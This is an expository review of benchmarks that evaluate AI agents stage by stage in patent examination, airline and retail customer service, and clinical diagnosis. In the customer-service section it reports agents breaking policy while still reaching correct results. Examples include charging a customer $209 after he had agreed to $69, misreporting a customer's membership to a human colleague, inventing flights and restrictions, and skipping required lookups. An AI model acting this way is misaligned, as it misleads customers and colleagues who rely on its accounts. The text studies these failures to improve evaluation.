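Which procedure is better depends on who makes the decision. An examiner who wants help with reading would probably prefer the feature-by-feature version, since it points to specific text and leaves the verdict to the examiner. An office that wanted an automatic verdict would do better with the simpler procedure, although neither is accurate enough for that. If they compared only the accuracy of the verdicts, both would choose the simpler procedure.

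### Office actions with and without the evidence

FiNE-Patents covers only novelty, and only one earlier document at a time. PatRe, by Wang and colleagues, covers the correspondence between examiner and applicant for 480 recent US patents, including 1,075 office actions. The models wrote their own versions of the office actions under the three conditions described earlier: with no references, with the true ones and with noisy search results. The true references include documents the applicant submitted and the examiner considered. The ten candidates in the noisy set are a mix of true references and patents found by a word-matching search.

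GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the examiner's about half the time under all three conditions. Allowances make up 44.6% of the office actions, non-final rejections 40.5%, final rejections 14.1%, and a rare procedural type the rest. A program that always answered "allow" would therefore be right 44.6% of the time. With the true references, six of the ten models beat that figure, but none by more than about five points.

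A model could also guess the decision from the history of the case. A final rejection normally comes after an earlier rejection, and nearly every case in the collection ends in an allowance. In later rounds, the models see the previous office action and the applicant's reply, so they can tell roughly how far the case has progressed. A program that used only this information would probably do better than one that always answered "allow", but Wang and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

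The true references may have made so little difference to GPT-5-mini's decisions for several reasons. The models tended to reject too often, and Wang and colleagues describe them inventing conflicts with prior art in applications that the examiner had allowed. If a model would reject an application anyway, a true reference can improve its reasons without changing its decision. The models also seem to have received short summaries of the references instead of the full documents, which would make it hard to check a claim feature by feature.

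The legal grounds changed more than the decisions. For example, 50.0% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's decisions were correct without any references, and 46.4% were correct with the true ones. But the share of its legal grounds that matched the examiner's rose from 46.6% to 56.3%. Someone looking only at its decisions would conclude that the references had made its work worse.

A wrong decision can also follow partly sound work. With the true references, Llama-3.3-70B matched only 9.7% of the examiner's decisions, by far the lowest figure. Yet the examiner had also used 54.7% of the legal grounds Llama gave, compared with 49.2% for GPT-5-mini. More than a third of Llama's errors came from calling a non-final rejection final, a serious procedural mistake that has little to do with understanding the invention. But its score for legal grounds is not strong evidence of understanding, since obviousness is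 the most common ground and so a safe guess.

In PatRe's second task, the models receive the claims, the references and the real office action, and write a *rebuttal*, the applicant's reply to the objections. A model judge scores the rebuttal's quality, and a separate measure records what share of the examiner's points it answers. GPT-5-mini answered 90.5% of them, and its rebuttals averaged 9.18 out of 10, compared with 4.89 for its office actions with true references. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much better at responding to objections than at discovering them. This is plausible, because the office action already lists the problems to address.

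The gap between the office action and rebuttal scores depends on who does the scoring. Three doctoral students in intellectual property scored a sample of 100 office actions and 100 rebuttals without knowing which model had written them. They gave GPT-5-mini 3.59 for its office actions and 6.85 for its rebuttals, a smaller gap than the model judge's. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap almost disappeared. The model judge had given its office actions 4.34 and its rebuttals 8.37, while the students gave them 4.33 and 5.05. The model judge may therefore have given high scores to rebuttals that sounded persuasive but weren't good answers.

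Decision accuracy was somewhat useful as a sign of quality. It correlated at 0.49 with the students' scores, compared with 0.68 for the model judge, and the two did equally well on a measure that considers only rankings. A correct decision makes it somewhat more likely that the office action is good, but much of the variation in quality remains unexplained.

### Searching a million patents

In PatEx-Bench, the benchmark introduced in *Novel or Not?*, the AI has to find the evidence itself. It works as an agent, using tools over up to 50 steps. It can search the collections of patents and papers by exact keywords, by a ranking based on shared words, or by similarity of meaning. The results show only titles, abstracts and basic details, so the agent has to open a document to read its claims. At the end, it submits an office action and a list of the references it relied on.

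This arrangement leaves a record of what the agent found, what it read and what it used. Let *G* be the set of documents that the examiner cited for an application, *S* the documents that appeared in the agent's search results, *V* those it opened and *R* those it relied on in its office action. Three measures of *recall*, the share of the correct documents that the agent reached, follow from these sets:

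- search recall = |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|
- visit recall = |*G* ∩ *V*| / |*G*|
- selection recall = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|

The vertical bars stand for the number of documents in a set, and *G* ∩ *S* contains the documents in both *G* and *S*. Suppose an examiner cited four patents. If the agent's search returns three of them, and the agent opens two and relies on one, the three recalls are 75%, 50% and 25%. The benchmark averages each measure over its 1,000 applications.

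The table shows some of the thirteen agents. PatEx-Agent-4B is a version of Qwen3.5-4B that the researchers trained on about 3,000 examination records produced by a larger model.

| Agent | Correct decisions | Legal grounds (F1) | Search recall | Visit recall | Selection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 56.9 | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6% | 51.6 | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% |
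| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9% | 50.2 | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| PatEx-Agent-4B | 82.9% | 45.7 | 38.7% | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.9% | 46.4 | 27.6% | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.7% | 38.9 | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% |

Qwen3.6-27B has the highest decision accuracy of the thirteen agents, but its lead over Claude Opus 5 is six applications in a thousand, which could easily be chance. Opus 5 relied on far more of the examiner's references, 32.4% compared with Qwen's 19.5%. Three model judges also gave its office actions a higher average score, 7.34 out of 10 compared with 5.96. One of the judges was Claude Opus 4.7, which might have favored Opus 5 as a related model, although the three judges largely agreed on the ranking.

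Other pairs of models switch order when they are ranked by references instead of decisions. Qwen3.5-9B made more correct decisions than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it relied on only 14.4% of the examiner's references, while DeepSeek relied on 24.7%. Even Claude reached an F1 of only 56.9 on legal grounds, so many of its correct decisions must have come with missing or unnecessary objections.

The recall figures also show where each agent lost the evidence. On average, about half of the examiner's references never appeared in Claude's search results. Claude saw the title and abstract of another 13% but didn't open the documents, and it opened about 3% but didn't use them. Someone trying to improve Claude as an examiner should therefore work on its searches first. DeepSeek found nearly as many of the references but opened far fewer of them, so it would gain more from better choices about what to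 read.

The tools may explain part of the trouble with searching. In its first 100 results, PatEmbed-Large, a search program trained on patents, found 46.0% of the patents that examiners had cited. Claude, which could rephrase its queries but had to use more general search tools, found 45.7% in the first 100 patents of its search. But better tools don't always lead to better examinations. When the researchers gave PatEmbed-Large to the small model Qwen3.5-4B, its search recall rose from 23.2% to 24.6%, while its selection recall fell from 12.0% to 11.6%. Both changes are small, but there was no visible gain in the references the agent used.

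The effect of training is also easier to understand stage by stage. Training raised the small model's search recall from 23.2% to 38.7% and its selection recall from 12.0% to 18.2%. The trained agent used more of the right references mainly because it found more of them. *Novel or Not?* interprets the gain as partly an improvement in using the documents the agent had found, but this seems wrong, because selection recall fell from about 52% to 47% of search recall.

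### What always answering "reject" would score

Whether 87% is an impressive decision score depends on how many applications the examiners rejected. *Novel or Not?* shows the distribution of decisions in a chart but gives no percentage in its text, so the default answer's accuracy (*g* in the earlier formula for outcome scores) is unknown.

The USPTO has a fast track for applications that another patent office has already found allowable. Its slides on the program (USPTO, 2025) report that examiners allowed 32.6% of these applications at the first office action in 2024. An older comparison published by the French patent office, INPI, describes the first-action allowance rate as "much higher" for these applications than for others. So probably well over two-thirds of first office actions on ordinary applications are something other than an allowance.

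The share of rejections in PatEx-Bench could be higher still. Its recall formulas require at least one cited document per application, which probably favours rejections, since examiners mainly cite documents to object to claims. The benchmark uses USPTO research data, but *Novel or Not?* doesn't name the dataset. One candidate, the USPTO's *Patent Application Office Actions Research Dataset for Academia and Researchers* (2017), contains 4.4 million office actions and draws only on rejections.

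If examiners rejected 70% of the applications in the test, always answering "reject" would match the smallest model, and the best agents, at 87%, would be 17 points ahead. If examiners rejected 85%, the same rule would beat eight of the thirteen agents and come within three points of the best. In that case, the 87% would mostly reflect that agents had learned to expect a rejection. Reporting accuracy separately for rejections and allowances would show whether this happened, and would require no new experiments.

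### What the examiner's citations leave out

The recall figures have the weakness already noted in answer keys built from citations, because an agent gets no credit for finding an equally damaging patent that the examiner didn't cite. Such patents may be common, because an examiner who has found one patent that defeats a claim has little reason to look for a second. Different combinations of documents can also support the same obviousness objection.

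Claude's 32.4% therefore doesn't mean that its evidence was wrong in the other two-thirds of cases. The collections contained every document the examiners cited, so the missing ones were there to find. But nobody checked how many of the uncited documents the agents used would also have supported the objection. Comparisons between agents are more reliable than the absolute figures, since there is no obvious reason for uncited alternatives to make up a much larger share of Qwen's references than of Claude's. Even so, a difference of two or three points in recall is weak evidence that one agent searches better than another.

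The problem also exists at the level of passages. European examiners write a *search report*, which lists the relevant documents and passages, and a fuller search opinion, which explains the objections. Earlier datasets used the reports because they are available in a structured form. Knappich and colleagues found that only 19% of the passages cited in the reports also appeared in the opinions. A system that named exactly the passages in the opinions would therefore have a recall of 19% if it were scored against the reports.

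The overlap can be low without examiners contradicting themselves, because the reports often combine references for several claims, whereas FiNE-Patents uses the opinions' references for the first claim only. Examiners also shorten their lists in the reports, writing "paragraphs 10 to 20" when they mean 10 to 13, 16 to 18, and 20. In that example, only three of the eleven paragraphs are superfluous, so shortening alone is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 19%. Because of both practices, a benchmark built from the reports would penalise a system for leaving out passages irrelevant to the claim it was judging.

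The opinions are a better answer key, but an incomplete one. Working feature by feature, Qwen3.5-397B found 56.8% of the passages that examiners had cited against a claim, but only 20.7% of the passages it named were among those cited. Some of the others may disclose the feature just as well, since patents tend to describe the same part several times. Knappich and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that gives partial credit for passages worded similarly to the cited ones. This raised the model's F1 from 27.4 to 55.1, but it also raised the score for random picks from 7.9 to 34.4. The model's lead over random choice hardly changed, so the higher score shows little more about its skill.

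The answer key for new features similarly treats whatever text the applicant added as the part that made the claim novel, but applicants also add text to make a claim clearer or to answer an obviousness objection. A model that correctly ignored such additions would lose points.

Knappich and colleagues regard the European records as unusually reliable because at least three examiners take part in each decision, but they have no figures on how often a second team of examiners would cite the same passages or how well that team would score on the test. To find out how much the answer keys miss, they could give examiners a sample of the documents and passages that the models relied on but the original examiner did not cite. If the examiners accepted only a few, the low recall scores would mostly reflect poor searching, but if they accepted half, the current scores would seriously understate what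 the models can do.

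## Customer service: correct results reached by breaking the rules

In patent examination, how an agent reached its decision matters mainly because it shows whether the decision can be trusted. In customer service, the process also matters in itself, because the customer goes through it. An airline that quotes a passenger the wrong price and then moves them to the right flight has treated them badly, even if its database ends up correct.

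### Scoring a conversation by the database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used tests of AI customer service. An AI agent serves the customers of an invented airline or online shop. It receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. A second language model plays the customer, with instructions about what to ask for and how to react to a refusal.

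When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. In some tasks it also checks whether the agent gave the customer certain information. Many customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on an ineligible ticket. In those cases the database should stay unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing, whatever its reasons.

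The database comparison takes few resources, is repeatable, and is good at catching forbidden changes. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people label 120 runs from a later version of the benchmark. In 11 of them, the agent had changed data against the policy. The database comparison failed all 11, while a small model that judged the transcripts passed them all. But the comparison misses corrupt successes, in which the agent breaks a rule and still reaches the correct result. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, with the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

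### Six checks on every run

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, set out to count such corrupt successes. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot and Mistral-Large-3 from the French company Mistral attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then served as the model judge. It read each transcript alongside the policy and the task's reference solution, and gave a yes-or-no answer on a series of checks. Four of these concern the agent's integrity:

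- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions followed the policy.
- *Policy faithfulness*: its statements about the policy were true.
- *Execution consistency*: it carried out the actions it claimed to have carried out, and reported the ones it did carry out.
- *Data faithfulness*: the prices, times and other data it reported matched the records.

Two more requirements concern the service. The agent must respect the customer's stated wishes, and it must answer every direct question or explain why it can't.

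These are not stage tests in the strict sense, because each check covers the whole conversation. But like stage tests, they locate a fault that the outcome score would miss. Cao and colleagues combine them with the outcome by multiplication:

revised success = outcome × compliance × policy faithfulness × execution × data faithfulness × wishes × questions.

Every term is 1 or 0, so a single failed check means failure, no matter how many others pass.

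### An upgrade agreed at $69 and charged at $209

In one of the Mistral runs, a customer named Omar Rossi has a basic economy ticket from Newark to Chicago in another man's name. He wants to upgrade it to economy, put it in his own name and add three checked bags. The agent looks up his profile, opens his four reservations and finds the right one, which cost $161 and was paid for with a gift card.

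The agent then tells Rossi, without looking up the fare, that an economy ticket costs an estimated $200. Because he paid $131, it says, the upgrade will cost $69. Rossi agrees to pay that from his gift card. The agent makes the change, and the system returns a new price of $340 and a charge of $209. The agent reports both figures and the $71 left on the card. It adds the bags, which are free for a Gold member like Rossi, and changes the name on the ticket. Rossi thanks it and leaves.

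The run received full marks because the cabin, passenger, bags and payment method were all correct. The charge was also correct, but Rossi had not consented to it. Cao and colleagues list three failed checks: the agent misreported data, ignored the terms Rossi had agreed to, and broke the rule that a customer must confirm the actual amount before paying. The product is therefore 0, even though the other four terms are 1.

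Cao and colleagues' account of the error is less convincing than the verdict. They blame the figure of $131, which they say the agent invented to make the upgrade look cheap. But $340 minus $209 is $131, so the system apparently valued the old ticket at that amount, and the other $30 may have paid for something else, such as insurance. The misleading number was the guessed fare of $200. They also write that Rossi left believing he had paid $69, although in their transcript the agent tells him about the $209. The agent was still wrong to tell him the price only after he had paid it.

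GPT-5 made a different kind of mistake in a case where the database never changed. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as a Gold member in its note to the human colleague who took over. The colleague relies on that note and might well grant the compensation because of it.

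### What remains of the success rates

The table shows the share of runs that succeeded before and after the six checks, and the share of the original successes that were corrupt.

| Model | Retail, before → after | Corrupt | Airline, before → after | Corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 → 0.58 | 27% | 0.60 → 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 → 0.27 | 56% | 0.48 → 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 → 0.16 | 76% | 0.40 → 0.09 | 78% |

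In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on outcomes but lower once the checks are applied. A company that chose between them by outcome score would pick the model that misled customers more often. The checks lower consistency even more. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks before the checks and 24% after them, and the other two models fell to 4% or less.

GPT-5's figures also show how small error rates add up. Its lowest average on any of the six retail checks was 0.83, and it averaged 0.97 or higher on four of them. Yet more than a quarter of its successes failed at least one check.

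The checks also show which kinds of error each model tends to make. In the corrupt airline runs, Kimi's most common error was a false or unsupported statement about the policy, which made up 48% of its errors. GPT-5's was an action or decision that the policy didn't allow, at 35%, although it made only 37 errors, so the ranking of its error types could easily change. Mistral's errors were spread more evenly, but wrong data was the most common, at 28%. A developer could use these differences to choose safeguards. An agent that has to look up a fare before quoting it would probably not have misled Rossi, but the same safeguard would do little about Kimi's most common error.

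### How far to trust the rates

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, so its scores may be biased. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124 of them, or about 95%, so by their reading false alarms were rare. But a review of flagged runs cannot show how many violations GPT-5 missed. If it tended to miss its own violations, its scores would be too high and the 95% would be the same. This makes its lead over the other models less certain.

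The swap between Kimi and Mistral doesn't have that problem, but it occurred in retail, where nobody reviewed the flagged successes. If the same share *f* of each model's flagged successes were false alarms, Mistral's corrected score would be 0.16 + 0.52*f* and Kimi's 0.27 + 0.34*f*. Mistral would catch up only if *f* were about 0.6, so the swap is probably real unless false alarms were much more common for Mistral than for Kimi.

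Im's results are a reason for some caution about judges that are given the policy, as GPT-5 was. With the policy, Im's strongest judge caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also marked most of the runs that the human labelers considered correct as failures.

The human reviewers weren't fully consistent either. On the same airline task, GPT-5 and Mistral both told the customer that insurance cannot be added after booking. Cao and colleagues describe this statement as correct for GPT-5 but as an invented restriction for Mistral. Mistral's run deserved to fail anyway, since the agent also promised a forbidden cancellation and offered a flight it had made up. In a run without those other errors, the reviewers' judgment of the insurance statement could have decided the result.

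The method ignores the severity of violations. A success is voided if the agent invents a flight, and also if it tells a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified but doesn't mention that the cabin can be upgraded. The range of 27% to 78% therefore measures how often a successful agent did something wrong, and the share of customers who would have been harmed must be lower. Cao and colleagues suggest that future work weight violations by risk.

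Some of the faults are in the benchmark, and one affected the GPT-5 run in which the customer asked about insurance. She had a family emergency and wanted to cancel or change a ticket that allowed neither. GPT-5 correctly refused, found her a new flight and asked her to confirm the booking. The model playing the customer said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not book the flight. The run passed because the database was unchanged. If GPT-5 had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the run would have failed. The run still counts as corrupt under the six checks because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer to a colleague against her wishes.

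Such problems are common in the airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original version lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, a follow-up with the same three models, Cao (2026) found that seven airline tasks depend on a question the policy doesn't settle. For example, the policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows a cabin upgrade, and doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade and then change flights. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its attempts at these seven tasks and 65% at the rest. An ambiguous rule is as much of a problem for a compliance check as for an outcome score, since the judge may count a defensible reading as a violation.

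Cao found no retail task affected in this way, because the shop's software blocks the doubtful actions. The retail tasks are clearer than the airline tasks, but nobody checked the flagged retail successes, whereas the airline verdicts had a human review.

### Newer models and narrower checks

Nobody appears to have repeated the six checks with newer models. The closest later test is *CXBench* by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which has 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. One task concerns a disputed bank transaction. If the bank wants the customer to confirm the dispute in writing, American rules require it to tell the customer so and give the address for sending the confirmation. An agent that forgets to do this still files the same dispute.

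Across seven models, 69% of the 840 runs reached the right outcome, but only 14% also followed the required process. Four out of five successful runs therefore broke the rules. The ranking of the models again changed when process was counted. GPT-5.4 reached the right outcome less often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (64% of runs against 78%) but passed both tests more often (21% against 13%). Most differences between pairs of models were too small to rule out chance.

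The judge in this study, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 runs, though Yu and colleagues had used those runs to refine its instructions. The choice of rules affected the results more than the judge's errors did, so a rate of corrupt success means little without the list of rules used to measure it. When GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself instead of leaving that to the software, under 1% of its runs passed both tests. After Yu and colleagues removed the checks that dealt with submission, 18% of the same runs passed.

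*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these difficulties by using code to check for a single fault, skipping a required lookup, on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a ticket and says she bought it this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, so the agent cancels without looking up the purchase date. If she told the truth, the result is correct, but the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied. Across six models, the agent skipped a required lookup in 8% to 17% of the successful runs that changed data. These rates are much lower than those from the six checks, as expected when checking for only one fault, and are harder to attribute to a model judge's errors or a faulty task.

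The latest models still break rules fairly often. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, published in October 2026, covers office agents and counts violations in all answered runs, successful or not. The four best models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, broke a rule in 22% to 24% of their runs. These figures can't be compared with those for corrupt success, but they make it unlikely that better models have solved the problem.

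### Work without a rulebook

All of these checks depend on written rules. Cao and colleagues note that two of their six checks cannot be used without an explicit policy, and that their method cannot assess unwritten professional norms at all. Customer service is an easy case because companies write policies for their staff, but much expert work relies on habits and judgment that no document fully records.

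People can disagree about whether an agent has followed a written policy. Im's two annotators read the same policy and the same conversations, but at first they agreed on only 65% of the runs. After meeting to settle on a common criterion, they judged the runs again and agreed on 74%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because both annotators now judged most runs compliant.

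## Clinical diagnosis: choosing tests, deciding when to stop, naming the disease

Medicine has guidelines for many situations, but none specifies which question a doctor should ask next when a patient keeps falling over for no obvious reason. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, describes such a case from Microsoft's research on AI diagnosis. For several months the patient had been falling repeatedly, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that were falling out. GPT-5, working alone, pursued a nerve disorder, ordered a series of tests and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, connected the gum and tooth problems with a past gastric bypass operation and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

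The same case would be easy as an exam question. The examinee would read about a patient with bleeding gums, bruises, a gastric bypass and very little vitamin C in the blood, and would have to name the disease. The question's author would already have chosen the decisive test and separated the relevant facts from dozens of irrelevant results. The examinee would also know that the evidence was sufficient, because exam questions are written to be answerable.

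A written case that supplies all the findings mainly tests the last part of a doctor's work. *DxDirector*, which presents an AI system for the whole process, describes how a doctor starts from a vague complaint, draws up a *differential diagnosis* (a list of diseases that could explain it), chooses and interprets tests, and revises the list until one disease stands out. A doctor can go wrong at any of these steps, even if they would have recognised the disease from a complete file.

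### The same patients with and without the test results

In *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the supplied findings help. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, contains 1,453 cases, of which 957 test diagnosis and 496 test treatment. The cases come from case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. The researchers used only reports published after July 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. GPT-4o sorted each report into a patient summary, the doctors' reasoning, and the diagnosis or treatment.

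At the first stage, the model receives the patient's complaint, history and physical examination findings, but no laboratory results or scans. It then requests examinations, and GPT-4o, which plays the patient and has access to the record, supplies the results. If the report doesn't mention an examination, GPT-4o replies that no information is available. The answer key is the list of examinations in the report. In one version the model makes all its requests in a single round, and in the other it has up to five rounds.

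The model then makes a diagnosis, either from the findings it gathered or all the findings in the report. Horstmann and colleagues compared carried-over and reference inputs in the same way with the fruit flies. Treatment planning always starts from the full record, including the correct diagnosis.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1, the best of the five models at diagnosis, and OpenAI's o3-mini.

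| Stage and input | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations in the report that the model requested, one round | 43.6% | 38.5% |
| The same, several rounds | 40.7% | 38.2% |
| Correct diagnosis, own findings from one round | 71.8% | 65.0% |
| Correct diagnosis, own findings from several rounds | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| Correct diagnosis, all findings supplied | 89.8% | over 83% |
| Treatment plan matching the report | 30.5% | 27.0% |

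Given all the findings, DeepSeek-R1 misdiagnosed about 10% of the cases. When it had to choose the examinations itself in one round, it misdiagnosed 28%. Assuming it would also misdiagnose the original 10% with less information, nearly two-thirds of its one-round errors came from missing findings. A test that supplied the complete file would not have revealed those errors.

Most of the models also got a smaller share of their reasoning steps factually right when they worked from one round of results than when they had the full record. Qiu and colleagues suggest that missing examinations make models more likely to invent reasoning. If so, an error at the first stage can lead a model to add falsehoods at the next, even if its input is only incomplete, not false.

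The examination scores are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 requested fewer than half of the listed examinations and still got 72% of the diagnoses right. In some cases the history and physical examination may have been enough. A case report can also list tests that doctors ordered to plan an operation or to rule out an unlikely disease. To measure how much the requested results helped, evaluators would need to know how often the model names the disease without them.

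Extra rounds improved the diagnosis but not the choice of examinations. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose by more than four points, although it requested slightly fewer of the listed examinations. Qiu and colleagues report that models often repeated requests that the simulated patient had already answered, and they credit the better diagnoses to the extra computation. The replies may also have helped. A reply that no information is available about a brain scan suggests that the real doctors didn't order one or didn't think it worth reporting. This clue is more useful over several rounds, when the model can still act on it.

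Many of the examinations the models requested matched nothing in the report. The share was more than three-quarters for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 58% for Baichuan-M1, the most selective model. Some of these requests were probably reasonable alternatives, but this answer key counts such alternatives as wrong, as does the one built from patent examiners' citations. The scoring also gives a needless blood test the same weight as a needless biopsy.

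Treatment has the lowest scores, but this may be due as much to the answer key as to the models. Doctors can often treat a disease in several acceptable ways, and a case report describes the one they chose. The grader, GPT-4o, consulted web pages to allow for this, but it still compared each plan with the report's. Without doctors' own scores on the same cases, it is impossible to know how far 30% is from good practice. All five models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better at every stage.

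### Correct diagnoses with faulty reasons

In 2024, Jin and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that GPT-4 with vision often gave flawed explanations for its correct answers to questions about medical images. The accuracy score doesn't reveal this fault, which is serious for a doctor who uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer.

MedR-Bench automates this kind of check. A system built on GPT-4o divides the model's explanation into steps and calculates three scores:

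- *Efficiency* is the share of all steps that contribute something new. Steps that only restate the patient's record, repeat an earlier conclusion or have no bearing on the diagnosis don't count.
- *Factuality* is the share of the contributing steps that are correct. For each one, the system runs a web search, summarises the top three pages and checks whether they support or contradict the step.
- *Completeness* is the share of the reasoning steps in the case report that also appear in the model's explanation.

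If an explanation has ten steps and two of them repeat the record, its efficiency is 80%. If seven of the other eight agree with the search results, its factuality is 87.5%. If the case report gives five reasons for the diagnosis and the explanation includes four, its completeness is 80%.

Human evaluators checked samples of the system's decisions and found 98% of those on efficiency correct, 99% on factuality and 90% on completeness. The completeness decisions are the least reliable, yet Qiu and colleagues use them to conclude that the models, which scored roughly 70% to 80% on completeness, often leave out critical steps. The doctors also wrote their reports after they knew the diagnosis, so a report may include arguments that nobody considered while diagnosing the patient. A model can reach the diagnosis soundly without those arguments.

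The factuality check has a different weakness. Qiu and colleagues describe it as comparing each step with general medical knowledge, not with the patient's record, so "Iron deficiency causes tiredness" would pass even if the patient's iron was normal.

Even so, faulty steps behind correct diagnoses probably remained common in some models. When Qwen-QwQ had all the findings, 84.0% of its contributing steps were correct, and it named the right disease in more than 83% of cases. But errors add up across steps, as they do across the patent examiner's stages. If each explanation had five such steps and errors were independent, only 42% of explanations would be free of errors, so many correct diagnoses would have included at least one false step. For Gemini, with 98.2% of steps correct, the figure would be 91%. The true shares of error-free explanations are probably higher, since errors tend to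 cluster in the same explanations.

The treatment results show the opposite combination. Most models' steps were more than 95% factual, yet fewer than a third of their plans matched the report's. Either the plans were acceptable alternatives, or the models stated true facts about the disease and then chose the wrong treatment. Checking the steps one at a time can't show which happened, because a false conclusion can follow true statements.

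A more recent study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, examined differential diagnosis. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases that could explain the findings. In practice the list comes first, because it determines which tests are worth ordering. A model that can't draw up the list may never order a test it needs, even if it can name the disease when given all the results.

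Rao and colleagues combine a model's accuracy in five domains of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and testing, by treating the accuracies as the corners of a polygon and using its area as the score. This penalises uneven performance more than an average does, but on an ordinary radar chart the score also depends on the order of the domains. A model with three perfect accuracies and two zeros would get 40% of the maximum area if the zeros were next to each other, and 20% if they weren't. The scores for the individual domains don't depend on the order.

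### Releasing the findings one request at a time

Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark*, or SDBench, tests the outcome, but the AI also has to do the work that leads up to it. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) first described the benchmark, and *Science* published the study in October 2026. SDBench uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them to teach doctors.

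A case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. The AI can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A second model, called the *gatekeeper*, has the whole file and releases only what the AI asks for. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results, so the AI must order a specific test, such as "CT chest with contrast", and interpret the results itself.

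The published cases contain only the tests that the real doctors ordered and reported. In early trials, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to requests for any other test, much as MedR-Bench does. Nori and colleagues found that this answer revealed which ideas led away from the correct diagnosis and discouraged the person or model from pursuing reasonable alternatives. They therefore had the gatekeeper invent results that fit the rest of the case, without marking them as invented.

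A drawback of the new method is that some of the evidence is now a model's guess about what a test would have shown. Since the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, its invented results could also hint at it. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but after discussion they decided that none had given the diagnosis away. This makes obvious leaks unlikely, but invented results may still be tidier than real ones, because a real test can miss the disease or suggest one that the patient doesn't have.

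A model judge scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, meaning the patient's care would be largely unchanged. A diagnosis would usually pass if it named the right infection but omitted a secondary detail, but not if it named the right type of disease with the wrong cause. In the validation, the judge disagreed with the physicians on five of 112 diagnoses and was too strict in four of them.

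MAI-DxO works through these cases by having one language model play five roles. The first ranks the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the favoured diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks the requests and reasoning for consistency. The system then asks a question, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis.

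### Counting the cost of the tests

An AI could do well on such a benchmark by ordering every scan and biopsy available. To discourage this, SDBench adds up what the investigation would have cost. A series of questions counts as one doctor's visit, priced at $300, and ends when the AI orders a test. The total is

300 × number of visits + the sum of the test prices.

If the AI asks some questions, orders a blood test, asks more questions and orders a scan, the total is $600 for the two rounds of questions plus the price of the two tests. A language model translates each order into a standard American billing code, and the price comes from a 2023 list published by a large US health system. More than 98% of orders matched a code, and a model estimated the price of the others.

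The table shows some results from the 2025 preprint. All the MAI-DxO settings use OpenAI's o3.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 and MAI-DxO with a budget were about equally accurate, but o3 spent more than three times as much per patient. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, which for the patient would have meant a series of additional tests, some painful or risky.

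One case shows how the extra cost can arise. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered expensive tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered early that the patient might have taken something in the hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

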